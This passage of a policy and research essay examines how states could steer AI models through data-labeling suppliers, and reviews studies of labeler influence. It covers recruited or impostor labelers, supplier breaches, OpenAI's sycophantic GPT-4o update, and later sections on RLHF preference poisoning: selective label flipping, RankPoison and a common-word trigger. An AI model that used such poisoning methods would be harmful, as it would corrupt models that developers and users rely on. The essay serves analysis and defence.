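To address foreign ownership, Hovde proposes requiring foreign investors in American labeling companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews investments for security risks. Covering every such company would require a rule change, but Hovde thinks new guidance under the current rules could cover those whose data trains models for national security or critical infrastructure. The agencies would also judge each deal against the wider pattern, since a government could build up influence through several small investments.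 The review depends on knowing who the real investor is, which can be hidden, as it was from Crypto AG's customers.

Large purchases give weaker access, because a customer can threaten to leave but can't appoint anyone. Chinese developers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roko's Basilisk's newsletter summary of Forbes reporting, *The $500M Side Door*. Mercor kept growing after Meta stopped buying, so it could easily survive losing a customer group that small. AfterQuery, another American supplier, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Appen, based in Australia, increasingly serves Chinese developers too, according to The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. A threat to leave would be more serious for any supplier that earned a large share of its revenue from Chinese customers.

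### Recruiting people who already do the work

A recruited labeler can corrupt only the tasks assigned to them, but a recruited team lead can affect other people's work, because leads explain the guidance and often check what the team produces. Recruiting a lead would also be easier to keep secret. A government that wanted 100 coordinated labelers would have to trust all 100, plus whoever recruited them, whereas one team lead could pass off a false instruction as a request from the customer, and nobody else on the team would need to know.

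An intelligence service could easily afford to bribe labelers. Doubling the pay of 100 workers like those Pidoux and colleagues surveyed in Africa would cost between $150,000 and $300,000 for six months. Specialists who earn $100 an hour write many of the rubrics, and bribing them would cost far more.

The closest real events are in commercial recruiting. Forbes saw messages in which a Mercor representative tried to hire a rival company's staff with signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million. One message promised to keep the conversation confidential. This was ordinary, if aggressive, hiring, but it suggests that a discreet offer of a large sum might not seem strange to senior people at labeling companies.

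Governments also recruit people with specialized knowledge. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China poaches such people through schemes such as the Thousand Talents program (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*). He described American AI developers as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Labeling companies are often even younger; Mercor, for example, was founded in 2023. But Lohn was concerned about theft, and someone who agrees to share what they know hasn't agreed to sabotage anything.

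The usual protection is vetting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American AI companies should check researchers according to risk instead of excluding foreigners. That could work for a few thousand employees. But many of Surge's million or so workers may do only a few hours of work, and a background check could cost more than their labels are worth. Checking only team leads and project managers, who have the most access, would cost less.

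### Placing workers under false names

A government can also apply for the jobs itself. An operator abroad uses the identity of someone in a country the contractor hires from and gets the same access as any other new labeler. One operator might run several accounts, so the plan can involve fewer people than there appear to be labelers. The person who lends the identity has to know about the fraud but not about its purpose.

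North Korea has placed workers in remote technology jobs for years, mainly to earn money for the government. They have got jobs at hundreds of the 500 largest American companies and bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*. They concentrate on contractor jobs because those are the easiest to get, and most labeling jobs are contractor jobs.

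The scheme that Kapko describes was much less successful. John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old American defense contractor with a top secret clearance, let others use his identity to apply for jobs. They submitted at least 88 applications and received nine offers between June and October 2025, with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. The longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Kurrle pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he didn't know of the connection at the time.

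One of the nine jobs was on a generative AI project for part of the US military. The company mailed a laptop to Kurrle's house in Virginia, where he kept it running so that someone abroad could control it. On a video call to check the new employee's right to work, the company noticed that the person on screen didn't look like Kurrle or match his age. It had paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of training, but it ended the job before any work on the military contract began.

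Investigators caught this scheme, so it probably makes the method look weaker than it is. Three weeks is also a short time for a software engineer, but a labeler can do a lot of work in it. At ten minutes per comparison, someone working 40 hours a week could judge 720 pairs of answers, far more than the average labeler contributed to NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. If a company dismisses an impostor after three weeks, many of that person's labels may therefore remain in the data unless the company removes them.

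American law already treats these schemes as fraud, and prosecutors have focused on the people inside the United States who supply identities and host laptops. Authorities have also seized cryptocurrency they linked to the schemes. A video check stopped the military job, but a platform that recruits many thousands of people would have to run such checks routinely and repeat them, since a genuine applicant can pass one and then hand the account to someone else.

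### Breaking into a supplier

Hackers need no help from anyone at the labeling company, so hacking can involve fewer people than any other route. Read access is enough to steal files. To change labels, hackers need write access to the records and must make the changes before the customer collects the data.

The closest real event was a breach of Mercor in March 2026. Attackers got in through a supply-chain attack, first compromising something from outside the company that Mercor relied on. Huxiu reports that four terabytes leaked and that a class action followed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and the pause was still in effect in late July, according to 茄子, citing Wired. The attackers stole data, but no public account describes them altering any labels.

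Altering labels would be harder. An intruder would have to find the items on the chosen topic among many projects, understand how the company stores its labels, and change them without creating a mismatch with backups or activity logs. Any item that several people had judged would need several consistent changes. But an intruder who managed this could flip labels by computer, so the effect would no longer depend on how many labelers a government could reach. The intruder would in effect become a hostile labeling platform, which researchers have simulated.

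Theft can also make the other routes easier. A government could use stolen guidance and rubrics to identify projects that touch on its interests, and stolen worker records to decide whom to recruit and whom to impersonate.

Screening investors and suppliers would do nothing against this route. The pressure to improve security comes from lawsuits and customers, and Mercor's experience suggests that this pressure is limited. In July, four months after the breach, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

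### Hovde's three risks

Hovde's white paper is the most complete policy analysis of the subject, but only a small part of it covers poisoning. Hovde addresses it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, and describes three risks.

Foreign competitors could invest in labeling companies to get hold of valuable American datasets and trade secrets, since these companies work closely with developers and often know what a new model is supposed to be good at. American developers could also come to depend on labeling companies under a competitor's control. Those companies could then withhold important data or, in the worst case, sabotage American models by poisoning them. They could also come to dominate the world market, since success brings in more data and more partners.

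The second risk looks distant for now, because four American companies hold more than three-quarters of the market for simulated workplaces and similar training data, according to an industry count in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). But Hovde's categories are based on a company's nationality, and the four routes other than ownership can all work through an American company. A supplier headquartered in San Francisco can have labelers in China, an impostor on its platform or an intruder in its database.

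Hovde argues that foreign suppliers' participation is healthy if the United States doesn't depend on any one of them for a critical kind of data, and if the suppliers have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations than to provide untrustworthy data on a government's behalf. Under those conditions, American developers get a wider range of data, and the United States gains some influence over how foreign suppliers handle security. Hovde doesn't propose a general ban on foreign suppliers.

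### Does reputation keep suppliers honest?

The argument about reputation amounts to a comparison of costs. Suppose $L$ is what a labeling company would lose if customers discovered the sabotage, $p$ is the chance that they would, and $C$ is what the government could do to the company for refusing. A company that cares only about money refuses when

$$p\,L > C.$$

Suppose a labeling company would lose $100 million if customers noticed that it had given in to government pressure, and the government could impose $10 million in costs on it for refusing. The company would minimize its expected losses by refusing if the chance of customers noticing is above 10% and giving in if it is lower.

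Developers notice bad data that makes a model worse. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* ("The hidden world of AI training data"; Z Finance, 2026) reports that Chinese developers now test suppliers one by one with ablation experiments. They train a model with and without a supplier's data, compare the results, and permanently ban suppliers whose data adds nothing. This is good evidence for Hovde's argument as it applies to crude sabotage.

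The same article describes a pattern in which a company wins an order worth 5 million yuan and passes it down through layers of subcontractors until the pay is only 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Workers label the first 5% of the data carefully, and the other 95% is padding. These companies risked their reputations by cheating, presumably because they expected buyers to look mainly at the first part.

Deliberate steering on one topic would be harder to find than padding. If a supplier did honest work on 99% of its items, its data would still improve the model, so the supplier would do well on an ablation test that measured overall performance. That would make $p$ in the formula small. A large $L$ might not make up for it, and Mercor's growth after losing Meta suggests that $L$ can be smaller than one would expect. Mercor isn't an exact comparison, though, because customers would probably forgive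 a company for being hacked sooner than for cheating them.

Reputation also protects only against the company's own decisions. Recruited labelers, impostors and foreign intelligence services have little reputation to lose. Hovde's condition is therefore most reassuring when a well-known company operates in a country where it can refuse the government, and when the sabotage would visibly damage a model. It is much less reassuring about a few corrupted labels on one political dispute.

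### The $500 million trade with China

Since August 2026, the American debate has mostly been about the opposite case, in which American companies supply data to Chinese AI developers. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labeling companies. That figure has since appeared in articles, newsletters and a congressman's campaign against the trade, usually without mention of where it came from.

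The figure is weakly sourced. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs in the labeling business gave it to Forbes and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Roko's Basilisk adds that the executives were estimating the size of the market. The public has no contracts or financial accounts to support this secondhand estimate.

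The known amounts add up to much less, roughly $90 million. Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and 2% of that is $40 million. AfterQuery adds $50 million or more. Surge, Turing and others would have to supply the remaining $410 million, which is possible given Surge's size, but neither Surge nor Turing has published a figure for China.

Two other sources suggest a smaller market. Z Finance puts China's total budget for core advanced data at one to two billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). Nathan Lambert, who visited leading Chinese developers in the spring, wrote that the data industry there was of fairly poor quality and that developers were often better off building training environments themselves (quoted in bayesiansapien, 2026). The estimates may cover different categories, because the Forbes figure includes every kind of labeling. Even at $500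 million, the six Chinese companies would average $83 million each, while Hovde estimates that each leading AI developer spends about $1 billion.

There is much better evidence that the trade exists than there is for its size. EconoTimes reports that in November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese developers, though the evidence varied by company. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba simulated environments for software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these contributed a great deal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

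Mercor's chief executive has since confirmed that the company has Chinese customers. He says they bring in less than 1% of revenue and denies helping anyone copy American models, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI billionaires fall out over Mercor"), citing Forbes. That is half the share reported for the second quarter, though the two figures may cover different periods. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia next year, Osawa reports.

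Scale AI takes the opposite position. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), posted on the company's website on December 5, states that Scale doesn't sell data to Chinese developers or train models for them, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. According to Roko's Basilisk, Scale abandoned a deal with ByteDance in 2024. The company also sells to the American military and competes with Mercor and Surge, so restrictions on the trade would help it.

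Congress has begun to look at the data sales. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a November 20 joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, is mainly about American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash using Chinese models. But its third finding includes a statement that American firms help supply the data that trains those models. The report makes 12 recommendations. Those listed in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) concern the models themselves, such as keeping them out of federal contract work. Fenkell says the committees also recommended that Congress examine the data sales.

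Representative Michael McCaul told the New York Post that labeling companies should give up their Chinese customers if they want government contracts (King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Dagher writes that virtually no law covers sales to these customers and proposes extending a Justice Department program that already stops companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. The program now excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including much of what labeling companies make. Under Dagher's proposal, the government would bar direct sales to listed Chinese developers, and suppliers would have to find out who really owned any other customer and what the data would train. Informants could collect 10% to 30% of the penalties, which would give the industry's tens of thousands of contractors a strong incentive to report violations.

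### A possible American route into Chinese models

All of these proposals treat the data as something valuable that China shouldn't have. The same sales could give the American government a way to influence Chinese models. If American contractors write the tasks and rubrics that train a Chinese model, an American agency could try to change that work through any of the five routes. Pressure at home would be the simplest. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract, so both have a government customer they would like to keep. There is no public evidence that the American government has tried this.

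Work of this kind can change a model. In September Mercor published an account of training Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. In a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, EconoTimes reports. The account doesn't mention any purchase by Alibaba. The training was honest and aimed at a skill, so the result shows how much a supplier's tasks can teach a model but not whether hidden steering would work.

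An American agency would face practical obstacles. Labeling companies sell some datasets to several customers, so a corrupted dataset could also damage American models. An exclusive order would avoid that, though Dagher notes that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much. The supplier also may not know how a customer will use its product. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that companies selling environments can't always tell whether developers use them for reinforcement learning or to generate example answers.

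The House committees warn that a company adopting a foreign model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer that buys American rubrics takes in some American judgments, even if nobody means any harm. Chinese officials have been discussing limits on training data leaving China, according to Dagher, but those limits would not apply to data coming in. A ban on these American sales would close this route into Chinese models, and Washington would lose whatever it learns from the trade.

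### The cost of excluding countries

A developer could protect itself from a government by refusing labels from that government's territory, but this would first hurt its model's performance in the languages spoken there. To replace labelers in mainland China, it could look for Chinese speakers in other countries, but they may know less about current usage and local life. They may also have strong views on the disputed topics. Replacing mainland labelers with Taiwanese ones would change the slant of answers about Taiwan without making the labels neutral.

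Adding India and Egypt to the list would hurt code labeling. Hovde warns that cutting off foreign data could leave American models with blind spots, and would rather have Indian companies depend on American customers than on Chinese ones.

Excluding a country's workers would do much of its harm to the workers themselves, almost none of whom would ever have heard from an intelligence service. A Kenyan earning $400 a month could lose that entire income without access to foreign customers. Exclusion also wouldn't stop a determined government, which could hire people elsewhere or use borrowed identities, as North Korea does.

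Under a narrower rule, a developer could keep hiring in a country but send the few items about that government's disputes to labelers in several other places. If 1% of a dataset's prompts concerned those disputes, 99% of the work would stay where it was. The developer would need to know each labeler's real location. It would also need to recognize the sensitive items in advance, which is harder for long rubrics than for single questions.

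### Five governments compared

The same questions apply to every government: which labels can it influence, what power does it have over the companies, and what obstacles does it face? The shares of labelers in the table come from HelpSteer3.

| Government | Labels within reach | Hold over suppliers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% of general labelers and 59% of science labelers; tasks and rubrics sold to Chinese developers | Federal contracts; threat of sales restrictions | Many people who could expose a plan; Chinese developers also build data themselves |
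| China | 13% of labelers on foreign-language tasks; nearly all labeling for Chinese models | Intelligence law; subsidies; published labeling standard | Few labelers on English tasks; American suspicion |
| India | 20% of code labelers; small-town labeling centers | Ordinary powers over local companies | Large outsourcing industry with foreign customers to lose |
| Kenya | Content moderation and classification of harmful text; almost no preference labels in HelpSteer3 | Ordinary powers over local centers | Little access to comparisons of chatbot answers |
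| Philippines | Content moderation, self-driving data, a few preference labels | Ordinary powers over local companies | Little access to comparisons of chatbot answers |

By this test, the United States has the widest reach, over both labelers and the largest labeling companies. American policy papers seldom treat this as a risk because their starting point is the safety of American models. A European or Indian developer buying American labels would have as much reason to ask about government influence as an American developer buying Chinese ones.

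China has the strongest formal powers over companies, but its reach into foreign models is narrow. Its reach is greatest for answers in Chinese, which its government probably also cares about most. India's reach is mainly in code, where a government could do more harm by planting weaknesses than by changing opinions. An Indian official who wanted to influence answers about Kashmir would find far fewer suitable labels, though Hindi or Urdu projects might offer some.

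Kenya and the Philippines could have more influence over what a model refuses to discuss than over its opinions. Sama's Kenyan staff helped decide what counted as harmful when they classified disturbing text for ChatGPT's systems. If a government got criticism of its leaders labeled as harmful, a model might avoid the subject. There is no sign that either government has tried this. But workers in both countries have few alternatives and little bargaining power, which would also make them easier for another government to recruit.

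## How labelers' shared habits already change models

A government can influence a model through its labelers only if a tendency that many of them share ends up in the model. Ordinary labelers offer a way to test whether this happens, because people who have never met can still like the same words, hold similar opinions or enjoy flattery. If such habits change models without any coordination, a shared hidden instruction could too. It is hard, however, to separate the labelers' influence from that of their labeling instructions, the base model (the model after pretraining) and the training method.

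### Why chatbots overuse certain words

Chatbots use some words much more than people do, and "delve" is the best-known example. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward found 21 words that had spread for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did.

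Juzek and Ward found no evidence for the popular explanation that labelers in Africa passed on words that are more common in Nigerian English, but the corpus they used was too small to rule it out. They looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many countries, and found no national variety in which the words were especially common. Most of the national collections have only about a million words, and even in a large collection of mostly news texts, "delve" appeared only about twice per million.

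In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward then tested whether human feedback causes the overuse. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one straight from pretraining and one after post-training, continue 9,853 scientific abstracts from the halfway point. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the first version to 51.4 in the second, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Since both versions share a base model, the change must have come from post-training. But post-training included demonstrations as well as preference labels, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Juzek and Ward blame the preference labels because nobody has linked the other steps to overused words.

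They next tested whether people like these words. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, scored each version by how heavily it used the suspect words, and picked 30 pairs with large differences in score but similar lengths. They then asked 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, which version they preferred overall. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 judgments, participants chose the version that used the words more heavily 52.4% of the time.

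That result is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. They call it highly significant, but their test treats every judgment as independent, even though each remaining participant supplied about 19. They also ran a regression that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of 49.3% to 55.5%. Because that range includes 50%, the data suggest a preference for the words but don't establish one.

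Even a preference this slight could matter if it is real. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of 0.096. If the starting model was equally likely to write either version, training with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would make the word-heavy one 1.2 times as likely as the other, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would make it 6.8 times as likely. A preference too weak to notice in any one labeler can therefore become obvious in the model, depending on the developer's settings.

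Neither experiment shows that people like "delve" itself. For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" or another of the 21 words because of the public backlash against them. The 2024 study, with 201 participants in India, was inconclusive overall, but participants preferred the plainer abstract when the other one had "delve" in its first sentence. Similarly, participants in the 2025 study chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". People may turn against a word once they associate it with chatbots.

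The 2025 study also can't show whether nationality matters, because it had no American or British participants for comparison. Labelers in those countries make many of the comparisons of English answers, at least in NVIDIA's data. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. One is that labelers tend to be young and may favor words that were already spreading before chatbots, as most of the overused words were. The other is that labelers in a hurry, wherever they live, may take an impressive word as a sign of quality. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found overused words in all 34 languages, with ideas such as "emphasize" and "importance" recurring in several. This adds to the doubts about Nigerian English as the source, because a regional English habit could explain the finding only if it carried over into other languages.

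The effect of instructions is unknown. Juzek and Ward told participants only to choose the version they preferred, whereas developers give labelers detailed guidance and keep it private. If that guidance told labelers to reward polished prose, models could learn the same vocabulary even if the labelers disliked it.

### Whose opinions a model expresses

Opinions are closer than vocabulary to what a government would want to change. The best-known early study is Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared each model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, using the score

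$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}}(q),\,D_{\text{group}}(q))}{N-1}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of possible answers to a question, and $W$ is the average number of steps each answer must move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. For example, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next option on a four-option scale, the score is $1-\tfrac{1}{3}$, or 0.67.

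OpenAI's base model davinci agreed about equally with liberals (a score of 0.774) and very conservative people (0.772). Its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, agreed less with both groups, but the score fell much further for very conservative people (to 0.661) than for liberals (to 0.721). Agreement fell with both groups partly because the new model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while real groups are divided. Overall, OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and well-paid Americans, whereas the base models were closest to moderates on lower incomes.

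Santurkar and colleagues noted that this fits what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. They warned that the match doesn't prove the labelers were the cause, because OpenAI hasn't said who labeled the data for its commercial models. A model from another developer, AI21 Labs, still resembled the base models after training on human feedback, so human feedback doesn't always shift models toward liberal opinions.

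Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied a similar score to seven openly available reward models. They aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education, almost the reverse of the 2023 result. The models also ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Reward models learn directly from preference labels, but each is also built on a base model, so these results may not reflect labelers alone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same preference data had different values depending on whether they were built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

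Pretraining text may also explain some of the political lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents are 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the open training datasets it examined. The imbalance correlates strongly with the political positions of most of the base models, which have not yet been trained on labelers' work.

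The best-controlled evidence on labelers comes from an experiment that varied only who gave the ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions involving gender. Everyone saw the same definitions and rated answers from the same pool of 1,761. The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

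Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality the group had rated. Women's toxicity ratings, for example, didn't significantly change emotional awareness. A language model did the scoring. Each person rated only five answers, so the groups didn't judge identical sets.

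The developer's choices mattered more than who the labelers were. Keeping every rating, instead of taking a majority vote, reduced toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women and men. When Ali and colleagues trained on both qualities at once, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's own answers against each other, cut it by 2.0 points with the same ratings. The choice of labelers therefore affects the model, but a developer can enlarge or nearly erase that effect while keeping the same labelers.

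### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. The update reflected a shared human weakness and made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish tests that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is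 unknown.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

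OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

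These raters were ChatGPT's users, not paid labelers, and nobody had told them what a good answer was. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy. The base model is also an unlikely cause, since the earlier version had behaved better and OpenAI describes these updates as new post-training. The remaining explanations are the users' habits and OpenAI's decision about how much weight to give them, and the habits would have done little harm without that decision.

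The user trial failed because people who tend to like agreeable answers were judging a model that had learned to give them. A developer could make the same mistake with paid labelers if the pool that trained a model also evaluates it. OpenAI found the problem within days because the flattery appeared in all kinds of ordinary conversations, but far fewer users would come across a changed answer about one border dispute.

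### From a shared habit to a chosen goal

A labeler's stylistic habits can affect far more comparisons than a political instruction can. A labeler who likes long words can favor them in almost any comparison, whether the question is about cooking or tax law. A labeler with instructions about a territorial dispute can follow them only when the subject comes up and the two answers differ on it.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training. Demonstrations changed the positions early and strongly. One set made a Llama model's answers on immigration 38 points more neutral, and another made them 15 points more supportive. Two popular sets of preference labels then had much less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues call minimal, though with one method support for action on climate change still rose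 by 27 points. In most pairs, both answers took roughly the same position and differed mainly in style, so the choice between them carried little information about politics.

The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that took opposite positions for 9,453 prompts. When the preferred answers favored immigration, DPO raised the model's support for it by 53 points. PPO, the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, barely changed the model's support because it penalizes drifting from the starting model. Labelers who only choose between answers can therefore move a model toward a political position if the paired answers take clearly different positions and the training method lets the model shift.

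Demonstrations are the stronger route for labelers' habits to reach models, but language models now write most of them. Bhatia and colleagues' examples came from chatbots, not labelers. In a related result from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most of the safety-related behavior in its Gemini models seems to come from pretraining and demonstrations, not from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this finding to other developers' models.

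Another obstacle is the number of labelers a state would need to influence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused Santurkar's poll questions to measure how a mixture of opinions in the training data affects a model. The researchers picked 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and trained three small models on mixtures running from all Republican to all Democratic answers. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the majority opinion. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model gave it more than 70% of the time. The models also leaned the same way, but less strongly, on questions that the training hadn't covered.

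This exaggeration works against a small group when most other labelers disagree with it. If coordinated labelers supplied 10% of the answers on a subject and everyone else gave the opposite answer, the model would express the group's view less than 10% of the time. The exaggeration would help the group if the other labelers were evenly split. If a fifth of the labelers coordinated and the rest divided equally, 60% of the answers would favor the group's view, and the model would express it more than 60% of the time. A state would therefore find it easier to change a model's answers on questions that already divide people than on questions where most people agree.

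Later training might remove the lean. A second round of demonstrations, this time with balanced opinions, brought Liu and colleagues' models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties, however far they had leaned. But balanced training with DPO left most of the lean in place. Smaller models also picked up some of the lean when they were trained on a slanted model's answers to ordinary reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions. A developer that uses one model to write training data for the next could therefore pass on a slant even if that data contains no political questions.

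## What labelers can do by choosing the wrong answer

Labelers who only choose between answers can change a model only by flipping labels, which means marking worse answers as better. Researchers have been testing label flips since 2023. In one experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for complete success, while in another, a large effect required flipping a quarter of them. Much of that gap comes from differences in how much of the model's behavior the attacker wanted to change.

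### Why the choice of pair matters

A reward model describes each answer with a long list of numbers, called features, and combines them using learned weights to get a score. A simplified reward model might have only two features, accuracy and support for some government's policy, with weights of 0.85 and 0. If answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B but one unit less supportive, A scores 0.85 higher, and the model predicts that 70% of labelers will choose it.

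An honest label for A pushes the accuracy weight up and the support weight down, each with a force of 0.3. A flipped label pushes them in the opposite directions, each with a force of 0.7. If one training step applies a tenth of the force, the honest label moves the accuracy weight to 0.88 and the support weight to −0.03, while the flipped label moves them to 0.78 and 0.07.

For each weight, the honest and flipped pushes differ by exactly one unit, whatever the weights' values. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the equivalent result for DPO in log-linear models, a simplified kind of model with fixed features and adjustable weights. An attacker who knows the features can therefore work out before training begins what each flip would do.

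A flip helps the attacker only if the answer it favors is more supportive than the other. The flip would have raised the support weight without affecting accuracy if A and B had been equally accurate, but it would only have made the model less accurate if they had been equally supportive.

Flipping labels at random reliably makes the model worse in general, but an attacker who wants to steer it has to select which labels to flip. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one answer that supports the policy and one that doesn't, and honest labelers chose the supportive answer in 500 of them. Flipping 50 labels at random moves about 25 in each direction, typically leaving an imbalance of about seven, which changes the gap in scores by only 0.03 in a random direction. If the attacker instead flips 50 labels from pairs in which the supportive answer lost, that answer wins 550 to 450 and gains 0.20. The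 advantage of selecting labels grows with the size of the attack, because the imbalance from random flips increases only with the square root of the number of flips.

### Making a model write longer answers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared flipping selected labels with flipping random ones in a full RLHF process. The goal was to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because AI companies usually charge by length. The study used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers, labeled to show which answer in each pair was less harmful.

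The RankPoison method starts with the pairs in which the labeler chose the shorter answer. It keeps those to which a reward model trained on honest labels gave similar scores, so that flipping the labels does little damage to the poisoned model's ability to judge harm. It then flips the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The model poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73.1% of the test prompts, and the average answer rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). Flipping a random 5% of the labels instead led to longer answers to 57.1% of the prompts and an average of 74 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random flips. Choosing which labels to flip therefore made the attack stronger and less noticeable.

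Wang and colleagues drew the random flips only from pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so the flips are a reasonable stand-in for labelers who follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer, in 5% of the data. Labelers who also avoided choosing obviously harmful answers and flipped only pairs with large differences in length might come closer to RankPoison's result. But when Wang and colleagues changed only 1% of the labels, RankPoison lost its advantage over the random flips.

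The same approach worked for another stylistic habit, the use of exclamation marks. After the researchers flipped 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the marks appeared at a rate of 76.3%, compared with 1.7% for the clean model. Honest labelers choosing the less harmful answer probably don't consistently favor or avoid exclamation marks, so few of their labels would counteract the flipped ones.

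The researchers also tried using the word "How" as a trigger for longer answers. They flipped labels only for questions containing it, without changing any prompts, because the word was already common. The model then gave longer answers to 70.2% of questions with "How", but also to 54.4% of questions without it. Labelers can therefore plant a trigger without writing anything if they use a common word, although in this test the effect spread to other questions. Harmful answers to questions without "How" also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%.

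RankPoison uses a clean reward model, which an outsider may not have, but the attack doesn't depend on it. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a separate model that detects harmful text, the attack worked slightly better, lengthening answers to 75.7% of prompts. The larger obstacle is that they searched the whole dataset for the best pairs, which an ordinary labeler can't do.

### Promoting one answer or making a model harmful

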